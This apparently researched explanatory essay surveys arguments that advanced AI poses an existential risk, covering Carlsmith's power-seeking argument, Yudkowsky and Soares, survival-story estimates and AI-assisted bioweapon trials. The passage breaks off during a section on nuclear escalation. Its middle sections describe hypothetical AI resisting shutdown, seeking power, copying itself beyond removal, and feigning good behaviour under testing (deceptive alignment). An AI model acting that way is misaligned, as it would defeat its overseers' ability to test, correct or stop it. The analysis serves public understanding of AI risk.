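# Arguments that advanced AI poses an existential risk to humanity, and how diplomats and security analysts have received them

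## What does it mean to call AI an existential risk?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For more than seventy years, some scientists and philosophers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause such a loss if machines became more capable than people and people could no longer control them. The argument had little to do with government for most of that time, but since 2023 ministers, diplomats and defence researchers have had to decide what they make of it.

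The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The precipice* (2020), classes existential catastrophes by the kind of future they trap humanity in: a world without people, a world in which civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or a world in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can escape. Extinction risk is narrower, covering only the death of every human. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as millions of deaths, from which humanity could recover.

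A war that killed a billion people would be far deadlier than anything in recorded history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the seven billion or so survivors rebuilt their societies. Even far higher losses can fall short of extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, gives the example of a pathogen that kills 99.99 per cent of humanity. More than 800,000 people would survive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, the disease would also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.

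Humanity could also lose its future through permanent subjugation, even if nobody died. A government could use AI to watch its subjects so closely that no opposition could ever form, and then spread its rule over the whole world. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a stable totalitarian regime that no one can remove among the existential risks from AI, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also includes a permanent dystopia.

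A disaster is existential only if the damage is permanent, which depends on what the survivors have left to rebuild with, so the death toll is a poor guide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that similar losses may be temporary in one setting and permanent in another, because the means of restoration differ. This makes existential claims hard to test. Even after the dead are counted, calling the damage permanent requires a forecast about the following centuries.

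Officials do not all use the words this way. In the U.S. Code (2022), Congress defined existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, a definition that excludes permanent worldwide tyranny. The meaning of "catastrophic" varies even more. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of the scale and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk. California's legislature set the threshold tens of thousands of times lower in SB 53, a law on large AI developers whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under that law, a catastrophic risk begins with the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident, or with more than a billion dollars of damage. Two negotiators could therefore agree that AI poses "catastrophic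 risk" when one is thinking of dozens of deaths and the other of millions.

Academic writers also use the term inconsistently. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find that both believers and critics switch between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether they mean different things. They propose reserving "existential" for extinction because most of the AI debate concerns extinction anyway. That would bring scholars into line with American law, but it would exclude outcomes in which people survive without any say over their future, which are the subject of several arguments about AI.

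*Democratising Risk* objects that the broad definition, which is based on the loss of future value, ties the whole field to the ethics of one group, which is utilitarian, longtermist (giving great weight to the very distant future) and transhumanist (hoping for technology to remake human beings). Most people do not hold those views. The objection is strongest for dystopian cases, where someone must decide which futures are bad enough to count. It is weaker for extinction, which people of almost any outlook would recognise and nearly all would want to avoid.

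Philosophers who accept the broad notion of existential catastrophe still disagree about how to define it, as Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* shows. If a disaster left humanity a one-in-a-million chance of recovery and humanity then recovered, the disaster would be existential judged by the prospects at the time (*ex ante*) but not by the result (*ex post*). Philosophers must also choose whether to measure the lost prospects by potential, which is roughly the best future still within reach, or by expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. An event that made the best future very unlikely but not impossible would destroy a great deal of expected value and hardly any potential. Governments have little choice but to reason *ex ante*, since they must decide before they know the result.

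### The vocabulary of advanced AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, comes closest to providing a shared official vocabulary for the technology. It is a scientific assessment on which nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations advised. The report uses "frontier AI" to mean particularly capable general-purpose AI, in practice the leading models of the day. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and California's law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, with little or no human direction.

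Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses "superintelligence" for a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Some governments use the word more loosely. Some arguments about AI and human survival need neither concept. Swoboda and colleagues note that the danger from misuse, meaning people deliberately using AI to do harm, does not require AGI, while the fear of AI pursuing its own goals typically assumes AGI or more.

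Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It does not require malice or consciousness. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded reaching the coin and reaching that spot together, and the agent had learned to go to the spot instead of the coin.

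Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues confine the term to severe cases, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Such a loss is catastrophic if people can eventually regain control and may recover, and existential if they never can. A permanent loss need not kill everyone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) allows for outcomes that range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

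Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but people could also cause it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the possibility that someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system. Loss of control also need not be sudden. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active kind, in which systems undermine oversight, from a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. In the slow version, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. This loss would be existential only if people could not reverse it.

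Much of this vocabulary dates from a time when the systems it describes were still imaginary. In July 2025 Brookings argued that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues were reporting that agents reliably completed some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour. As of December 2026 the leading models often complete software work that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and they can work in large teams. They write most of the code at the companies that build them and do a growing part of those companies' research. Sceptical arguments based on the clumsiness of earlier agents are now much weaker. However, loss of control would also require a system that tends to use its abilities against human wishes, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

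### From Turing to the extinction statement

The worry is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, raised the prospect of machines taking control in a piece published decades after his death. His reference point, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* records, was Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which the machines never take over. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, voiced similar concerns.

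In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than people can, that those machines could design better ones still, and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument made speed part of the worry, because if he was right, people might have little time between building a machine roughly equal to them and facing a greatly superior one. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

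Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examines why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. In its best-known example, a machine's only goal is to make paper clips. The goal is harmless, but Bostrom argues that a sufficiently capable machine would take resources from everything else to pursue it and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. The central dispute about control is whether real systems would behave this way. In the same year, the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote about the worry for a general audience. They said that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

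OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in late 2022, brought these arguments to a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest experiments. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that officials and journalists have quoted ever since. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carries the May 2023 date, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported the statement the same day. Some later accounts misdate it, including Vermeer's article, which puts it in 2024.

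The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* drew more attention for its signatories than for its wording. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed it. So did the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic), though Meta's leaders did not. Signatories from government and diplomacy include Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed.

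Such a broad coalition was possible because the sentence was so short. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the gravest risks, and they left out anything that might have divided the signatories. The sentence contains no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy. It is good evidence that many of the people who know the technology best thought the danger deserved government attention, but it doesn't show that they agreed on the reasons, and it is not a substitute for an argument.

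### Why diplomats and security analysts matter

Diplomats' judgement matters because no single government can remove a risk of this kind. A system built in one country could do harm in every other, and a state that slows its own developers may let a rival take the lead. Any common limit on AI would need negotiators who think the danger is real enough to justify using their bargaining power on it, and who can persuade their governments that it is.

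Security analysts assess threats for governments and research institutes. They rarely decide policy, but they influence which dangers a state plans for. In 2022 Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with representatives of other senior officials, including the Secretaries of State and Defense. The law names threats from emerging technologies alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. RAND researchers carried out an assessment under that law (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024). Such analysts are used to studying missiles and pathogens, so they tend to ask how a threat would physically cause damage, whereas an AI researcher might start with the system's goals.

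The soundness of the argument, its credibility to officials and whether states act on it are separate questions. States prepare for asteroid impacts that nobody expects soon. They may also take a danger seriously and do nothing, because acting alone looks costly or pointless. Brookings observed in 2025 that policymakers were inclined to dismiss existential risk from AI as overblown and speculative, but their reaction does not show whether the argument is sound.

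The reception of existential-risk arguments affects what public bodies study, because those bodies have limited staff and money and must choose among risks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI safety institute has loss of control within its mandate, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

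## How does the argument that humans could lose control of AI work?

The argument often begins with a comparison between species. Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, and this seems to be because humans are better at planning, learning and cooperating, not because they are stronger. If people build machines that surpass them in those abilities, the machines might decide what happens to people. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no control over how humans evolved, whereas developers control much of the process that produces an AI system.

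Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, therefore sets the argument out as explicit premises. Other writers divide it differently, but most versions contain these five steps:

1. People will build highly capable AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
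3. Such systems will have reason to gain power and resist correction, because both help with almost any goal.
4. Some of them will be capable enough to succeed.
5. Humanity's loss of power will be permanent.

### Capable systems with goals

Carlsmith's report concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They plan using models of the world that are accurate enough to represent the consequences of gaining or losing power. Developers have strong reasons to build such systems because planning is useful for many tasks. In 2021 Carlsmith saw a one-in-five chance that these incentives would prove weak, for instance because collections of narrow, specialised tools would do the work instead. Companies now sell AI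 agents, which makes that outcome look much less likely.

Whether such systems have goals in the relevant sense is harder to settle. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a detailed criticism of the argument, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that many versions treat an AI system as close to a maximiser of expected utility. Such an agent scores every possible outcome and always takes the action with the highest average score. Real systems may not work like that. Carlsmith deliberately avoids this model and requires only that a system plan towards an objective, but this weaker assumption supports a weaker conclusion. A maximiser pursues its objective as far as it can, while a system with several loosely connected aims may stop well short of that, as people usually do. Doubts about goal-directedness are therefore less about whether AI agents will exist than about how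 far one would go in pursuing its aims.

### Why a system may pursue the wrong goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee that a machine will do what is right. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program built to lose. Making it more intelligent makes it better at losing, but doesn't make it try to win or to reduce poverty, even after it has learned what people mean by "good".

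The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the wider argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say that skill at finding means to a fixed end may well be compatible with any goal, but a machine with the general intelligence to overpower humanity might also be able to reflect on its ends. Olle Häggström defends the argument against them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), though he concedes that the danger might disappear if objective moral truths exist and a superintelligence would discover and act on them. He doubts this, and concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without eliminating it. Carlsmith cautions, in a point he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers, that the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, and that intelligence and decent goals could still tend to go together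 in practice. The thesis implies that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but to show that the goals of real systems will be bad, the argument relies on how developers train them.

Developers may reward the wrong thing. In one case that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Even a well-chosen reward can produce the wrong goal. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to value the keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Like the coin-collecting agent in the previous section, it had learned to pursue something that accompanied success during training. Training adjusts a system until its behaviour scores well, but many goals can produce the same high-scoring behaviour until circumstances change.

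Stuart Russell imagines someone asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given tumours to every living person so that it can run medical trials. Thorstad doubts that a capable system would be so obtuse. When he put the scenario to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and replied that its aim would be to save lives without causing needless harm. He also argues that ordinary misalignment is very little evidence of catastrophic risk. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. According to Thorstad, no known case of a misgeneralised goal comes close, and many involve very simple systems.

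The objection works well against the cancer story, which needs a machine that follows instructions so literally that the result is disastrous. It works less well against misgeneralisation, because a system can understand a moral rule without acting on it, just as the losing chess program can understand what winning is. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that the model understood, but much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do given the opportunity.

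### Why power helps with almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents with very different goals have the same intermediate aims. A system searching for a cancer drug would benefit from more computers and money, and it will find nothing if someone switches it off. The same is true of a system trying to prove theorems or sell insurance. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, treats this "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one of two influential arguments for AI catastrophe.

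Power-seeking also separates loss of control from an industrial accident. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A system that sought power against its developers' wishes would work against the people trying to stop it.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the thesis mathematically. As a simplified example, suppose the world can end up in ten different states, and that switching an agent off leads to one of them while leaving it on keeps the other nine within reach. If a goal picked at random is equally likely to rank any of the ten highest, staying on is the better choice for nine goals out of ten. Turner and colleagues generalise this reasoning about keeping options open. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises their result as showing that certain symmetries in an environment are enough for optimal policies, the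 best possible strategies for a given reward, to tend to seek power. Training neither picks goals at random nor guarantees the best strategy, so the theorem is a better guide to which strategies would work best than to what a trained system will do.

Thorstad's main criticism concerns this same gap. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals, and an agent that pursues some power may not pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet Thorstad would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people seek to rule the world, partly because most find the prospect unappealing. The argument for existential risk needs agents that would pursue power that far, and Thorstad finds that neither the informal defences nor the theorems establish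 that AI agents would.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two sides. His formal analysis finds that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may have little predictive use, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. He concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. That qualification matters for the bank example because human restraint comes partly from values and partly from weakness, since nobody who tries to take over the world can expect to succeed. Weakness would not restrain a system far stronger than its opponents, so its developers would have to depend entirely on having given it values that do.

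In one respect, Carlsmith's argument requires less than Thorstad demands. It needs only some deployed systems to seek power on a huge scale, so it can hold even if most do not. Thorstad's objection is strongest against Carlsmith's further claim that building safe systems will be much harder than building unsafe ones that look attractive. That claim fails if useful systems can easily have values that limit their pursuit of power, as most people's values do.

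### Why good behaviour in testing is weak evidence

Developers might discover bad goals by testing a system before they release it, but a system with long-term goals may have reason to behave well while people are watching. According to *Institutional AI*, a system that has learned which behavior earns reward in training could behave that way as a means of avoiding modification or shutdown. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

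Passing a test would then be little evidence that a system is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a system has dangerous goals. If a safe system and a deceptive one would both pass 99 times out of 100, the chance is still one in ten after the system passes. A test can change that estimate only if the two would pass it at different rates.

Tests can give misleading results even when a system is honest. They cover only a sample of situations and may miss the dangerous ones, since nobody can safely give a system a real chance to seize power to see what it does. Good conduct after release does not prove that a system is safe either. Carlsmith suggests that a system might cooperate for years because openly seeking power is not yet worth the risk of detection, then change course once other events have weakened human institutions.

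Carlsmith does not think this kind of deception is inevitable. The system would have to care about what happens after its release, stand to gain enough from it, and escape detection by people who will probably be looking. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems. When *Institutional AI* appeared in January 2026, there was strong evidence of systems exploiting flaws in their rewards, growing evidence of misgeneralised goals, and no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. The paper attributes the lack of such an example to the limits of current systems rather than to an error in the theory. This may be correct, but the same explanation could be given if the theory were false, so the absence of examples cannot count in the theory's favour.

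### Whether an AI system could succeed

An AI system that seeks power may not be able to get it. Carlsmith lists means a system might use, including hacking, buying or stealing computing power to run more copies of itself, earning money, paying or deceiving people, and taking control of automated factories and weapons. Copies of one system might also coordinate far better than human groups. But these means have limits. A system that outperforms the best individual does not necessarily outperform the best organisations, especially if they have trustworthy AI of their own. A factory for advanced chips costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. Some science needs laboratories, workers and slow experiments.

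Carlsmith also expects people to respond to early failures with recalls, new laws and possibly international bans, much as some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. These corrections might come too late if the technology advances very quickly, as it would in I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. If the first generation of systems took a year to build, and each later generation took half as long as the one before, ten generations would arrive in less than two years. Regulators would have hardly any time to learn from one generation before they faced the next. The real pace might be much slower, because better AI also requires computing power, data and feedback from the physical world.

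Unlike some earlier writers, Carlsmith does not rely on an intelligence explosion. Even if progress is gradual, making systems safe may be expensive or reduce their performance, so a cautious developer can lose ground to a reckless one. Society could then keep deploying the systems even as it saw their failures get worse.

In Carlsmith's account, the loss of control could become permanent if, for example, a system made so many backup copies of itself that removing them all would mean shutting down the internet. Humans and AI systems might settle into sharing power, but a system with long-term goals would still have reason to increase its share. A few philosophers question whether losing control would be bad, since AI successors might live well or create a good world. Carlsmith accepts that sharing power with AI may one day be right, but he thinks it would be catastrophic for humans to lose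 the ability to make that choice.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith divides the argument into six conditions and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The deadline is 2070.

| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building capable, planning, strategically aware systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
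| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 per cent. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six conditions.

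Doubling the third probability, on the difficulty of building safe systems, to 80 per cent doubles the total to 10.3 per cent. With that probability back at 40 per cent, a reader who thinks events since 2021 have shown that the first two conditions hold can set both to 100 per cent, which gives a total of 9.9 per cent. If the same reader also expects societies to contain nearly all such failures, and cuts the fifth figure from 40 to 10 per cent, the total falls to 2.5 per cent. It is hard to change one number without changing others. Carlsmith put the difficulty of safe design at 40 per cent partly because researchers might have fifty years to solve the problem, and that reason is weaker if the systems arrive sooner.

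His low and high inputs produced totals from about 1 to about 40 per cent, and he said his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also mentioned that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. The figure is best read as showing where he had doubts.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the six conditions. When he left for Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and doesn't mention the six conditions, so it isn't a direct update of the earlier one. He added that no developer, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe enough.

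### The near-certain version

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think all these numbers are far too low. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), consider the book the closest thing to a canonical statement of the argument.

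Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their argument on how AI is trained. They argue that developers grow modern AI rather than craft it, because nobody writes the code that produces its behaviour. Training makes billions of small numerical adjustments that no one can directly inspect, and the resulting system may differ greatly from what its developers intended. Their main analogy is human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes yet produced people who use contraception. In a passage that Prometheus Root's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes, they predict systems that will not hate humans but will have "weird, strange, alien preferences". They expect these systems to pursue those preferences until humanity is extinct.

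The book and Carlsmith differ partly because they address different questions. The book is about what happens if someone builds superhuman AI, while Carlsmith's 5 per cent accounts for the chance that nobody builds the relevant systems by 2070. Taking his first two conditions as given raises his figure to about 10 per cent, which is still far from certainty. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a failure.

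Lawfare's review finds that the book leaves both of those questions open, along with a third about what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, from Timothy B. Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, argues that the weakest step in the book's argument is the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring enough power to kill everyone. Many people in the industry accept that claim, but the article argues that the book exaggerates how far AI will transform the world and underestimates how easily people can keep control. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the authors do not fully explain some of their premises.

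A claim of near-certainty also has to meet a very high standard of proof. If an argument has five independent steps, each must be about 99 per cent likely for the conclusion to be 95 per cent likely. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the steps are not independent, because a system intelligent enough to make one of them true would probably make several true. But then the argument depends almost entirely on the claim about how much power intelligence brings, which *Understanding AI* disputes.

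### Counting the ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) start with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They then ask how people could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming that powerful, humanity could ban the research, the systems could have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people could reliably detect and disable any systems that do have such a reason.

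Cappelen and colleagues see a different difficulty with each of these. Money, talent and recent progress all count against a scientific barrier. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though every party would profit from continuing to develop AI. Competition for resources and human attempts to control AI would tend to bring its goals into conflict with ours. Safeguards must become more reliable as systems grow more powerful. In a reply to critics, they also doubt that people could deter systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

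If each story has a 50 per cent chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail and humanity is destroyed is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. The chance of destruction rises to about 66 per cent if each story has a 10 per cent chance, and falls to one in ten thousand if each has a 90 per cent chance. The 6.25 per cent is similar to Carlsmith's figure but does not confirm it, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years rather than the period to 2070. They also leave out futures in which AI holds political control but people remain largely free in their personal lives.

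The estimated probability of doom can depend heavily on whether an argument lists conditions for doom or conditions for survival. Suppose someone tends to give any plausible condition an 80 per cent chance. If doom requires six such conditions, its probability is 26 per cent, but if survival requires six, the probability of doom is 74 per cent. People are often reluctant to call any single step nearly certain, so a longer list tends to lower the probability of the final outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges this bias, and his appendix recasts the argument with three conditions instead of six. His estimate is still about 5 per cent, though he admits that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six.

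In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of Carlsmith's work, one commenter objected that a 5 per cent chance of doom meant 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster would happen, which seemed high. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the problem to Carlsmith asking whether the world will avoid a catastrophe, rather than whether it will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Carlsmith replied in the draft report discussion that refusing to divide a claim into parts can hide how many conditions it depends on.

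*AI Survival Stories* raises estimates in a subtler way. Any one of its four stories is enough to save humanity, so destruction requires all four to fail, and the probabilities are multiplied much as they are in Carlsmith's report. The difference is that a decision-maker starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for a way out, as *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) describes the method. Sceptics then have to say which safeguard will work, and can no longer just point out that the disaster is speculative. That is a fair demand of someone confident of survival, but it doesn't establish the starting assumption, for which Cappelen and colleagues still need their two premises.

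The list of stories may also be incomplete, and some stories may overlap. Marco Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of the paper, notes that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if some of it is aligned, so oversight is less likely to work if alignment has failed. Allowing for this raises Grossi's estimate from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent, and allowing for a similar link between oversight and a research ban raises it to 10.4. The correction applies only to people who had overlooked the connection, since Cappelen and colleagues had already asked for the chance that oversight works after the other safeguards fail. Stories that nobody has thought of would lower the estimate. One additional story with a 50 per cent chance would halve the original figure to 3.1 per cent, and four would reduce it to 0.4. Since nobody knows how many there are,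 Grossi concludes that there may be no defensible value, or even range, for the overall probability.

The stories also imply different policies. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if a ban is the best hope, governments should be ready to use an AI accident as an opportunity to impose one. If alignment is the best hope, people should look for terms on which AI systems would be content to coexist with them. Oversight would require heavy investment in preventing accidents and monitoring AI systems. Grossi warns that these policies can interfere with each other. For example, a ban that slowed safety research and then collapsed could leave people facing a powerful system with outdated means of controlling it.

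## How else could AI threaten human survival?

Carlsmith's argument, like Yudkowsky and Soares's version, which treats catastrophe as nearly certain, depends on AI systems that seek power for themselves. AI could also contribute to a catastrophe while doing what its users asked. It could help a terrorist make a weapon, hurry two nuclear powers into a war, make human workers unnecessary, or let a ruler govern without anyone's cooperation.

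Some of these dangers should worry even people who think superintelligence is unrealistic. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by builders of the first atomic bombs, sorts opinion on AI into three camps in its report *Converging Risks* (2026). One camp thinks AI is overhyped, another sees it as a powerful but "normal" technology comparable to electricity, and the third expects autonomous systems that may escape human control. The report mostly considers the second and third views, without choosing between them. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, funded the report.

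### Biological weapons

The most discussed form of misuse is a biological attack, in which someone who wants to kill on a huge scale releases a pathogen that spreads faster than health authorities can contain it. Very few people have both the desire and the skill to do this. Suppose one person in a million would start a pandemic if they could. A group of 30,000 people with the right training would probably include no one willing to do so. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people, about thirty would be willing. These numbers are invented, but they show why researchers focus on how much AI helps novices.

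AI is one of several things lowering the barrier. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report led by a former White House homeland security adviser, also cites laboratory automation and cheaper DNA synthesis. It concludes that new actors are gaining access to capabilities that once required a state programme.

The largest public trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave novices little practical help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks relevant to work with viruses. About half had only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups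 rated YouTube their most helpful resource. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

Results from computer-based biology tests are more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered.

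One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practical experience. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found when they examined transcripts from the laboratory trial (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026). Models from 2026 are more accurate, so the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. Only a new trial would show whether better advice allows more novices to finish.

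Bengio and colleagues report that major developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the developers' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models do help, but it is a sensible reason for caution. Specialised biological AI tools have far less protection. Researchers surveyed 375 of them and found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

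Trials with novices also cannot show how much AI helps trained scientists. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that scientists' recent use of AI to produce novel viruses is a reason to build layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026) disputes the novelty of one such set of viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. eukaryote compares them to a paraphrase of a famous poem by a model that has read 134 copies of it, and does not count such a paraphrase as a new poem. eukaryote would still like this research to stop.

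A successful attack would most probably cause a catastrophe from which humanity could recover, though a permanent collapse is possible. Extinction is much harder to cause because isolated people could survive, as in Vermeer's example. RAND has examined this obstacle in detail. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* counts engineered biology among the threats to civilisation and finds that extinction cannot be ruled out, however unlikely it seems.

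The main doubt about this argument is whether a lack of information is what stops attackers. They also need materials, practical skill and a motive for releasing a pathogen that could kill their own families and supporters. AI also helps scientists develop vaccines and detect outbreaks, so its net effect depends partly on whether defenders adopt it as quickly as attackers do.

### War between nuclear powers

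AI could help start a nuclear war without controlling any weapons. Maas (2023) warns that even military AI used to gather intelligence or manage logistics could indirectly lead to a global catastrophe.

In a scenario described by the Federation of American Scientists, an AI system misreads a harmless event as an attack, perhaps because an enemy has fed it false data. Officers cannot tell how it reached its conclusion, and they have less time to check because AI has sped up everything else. They act before anyone finds the mistake, and the other side responds. A similar error occurred without AI in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was wrong.

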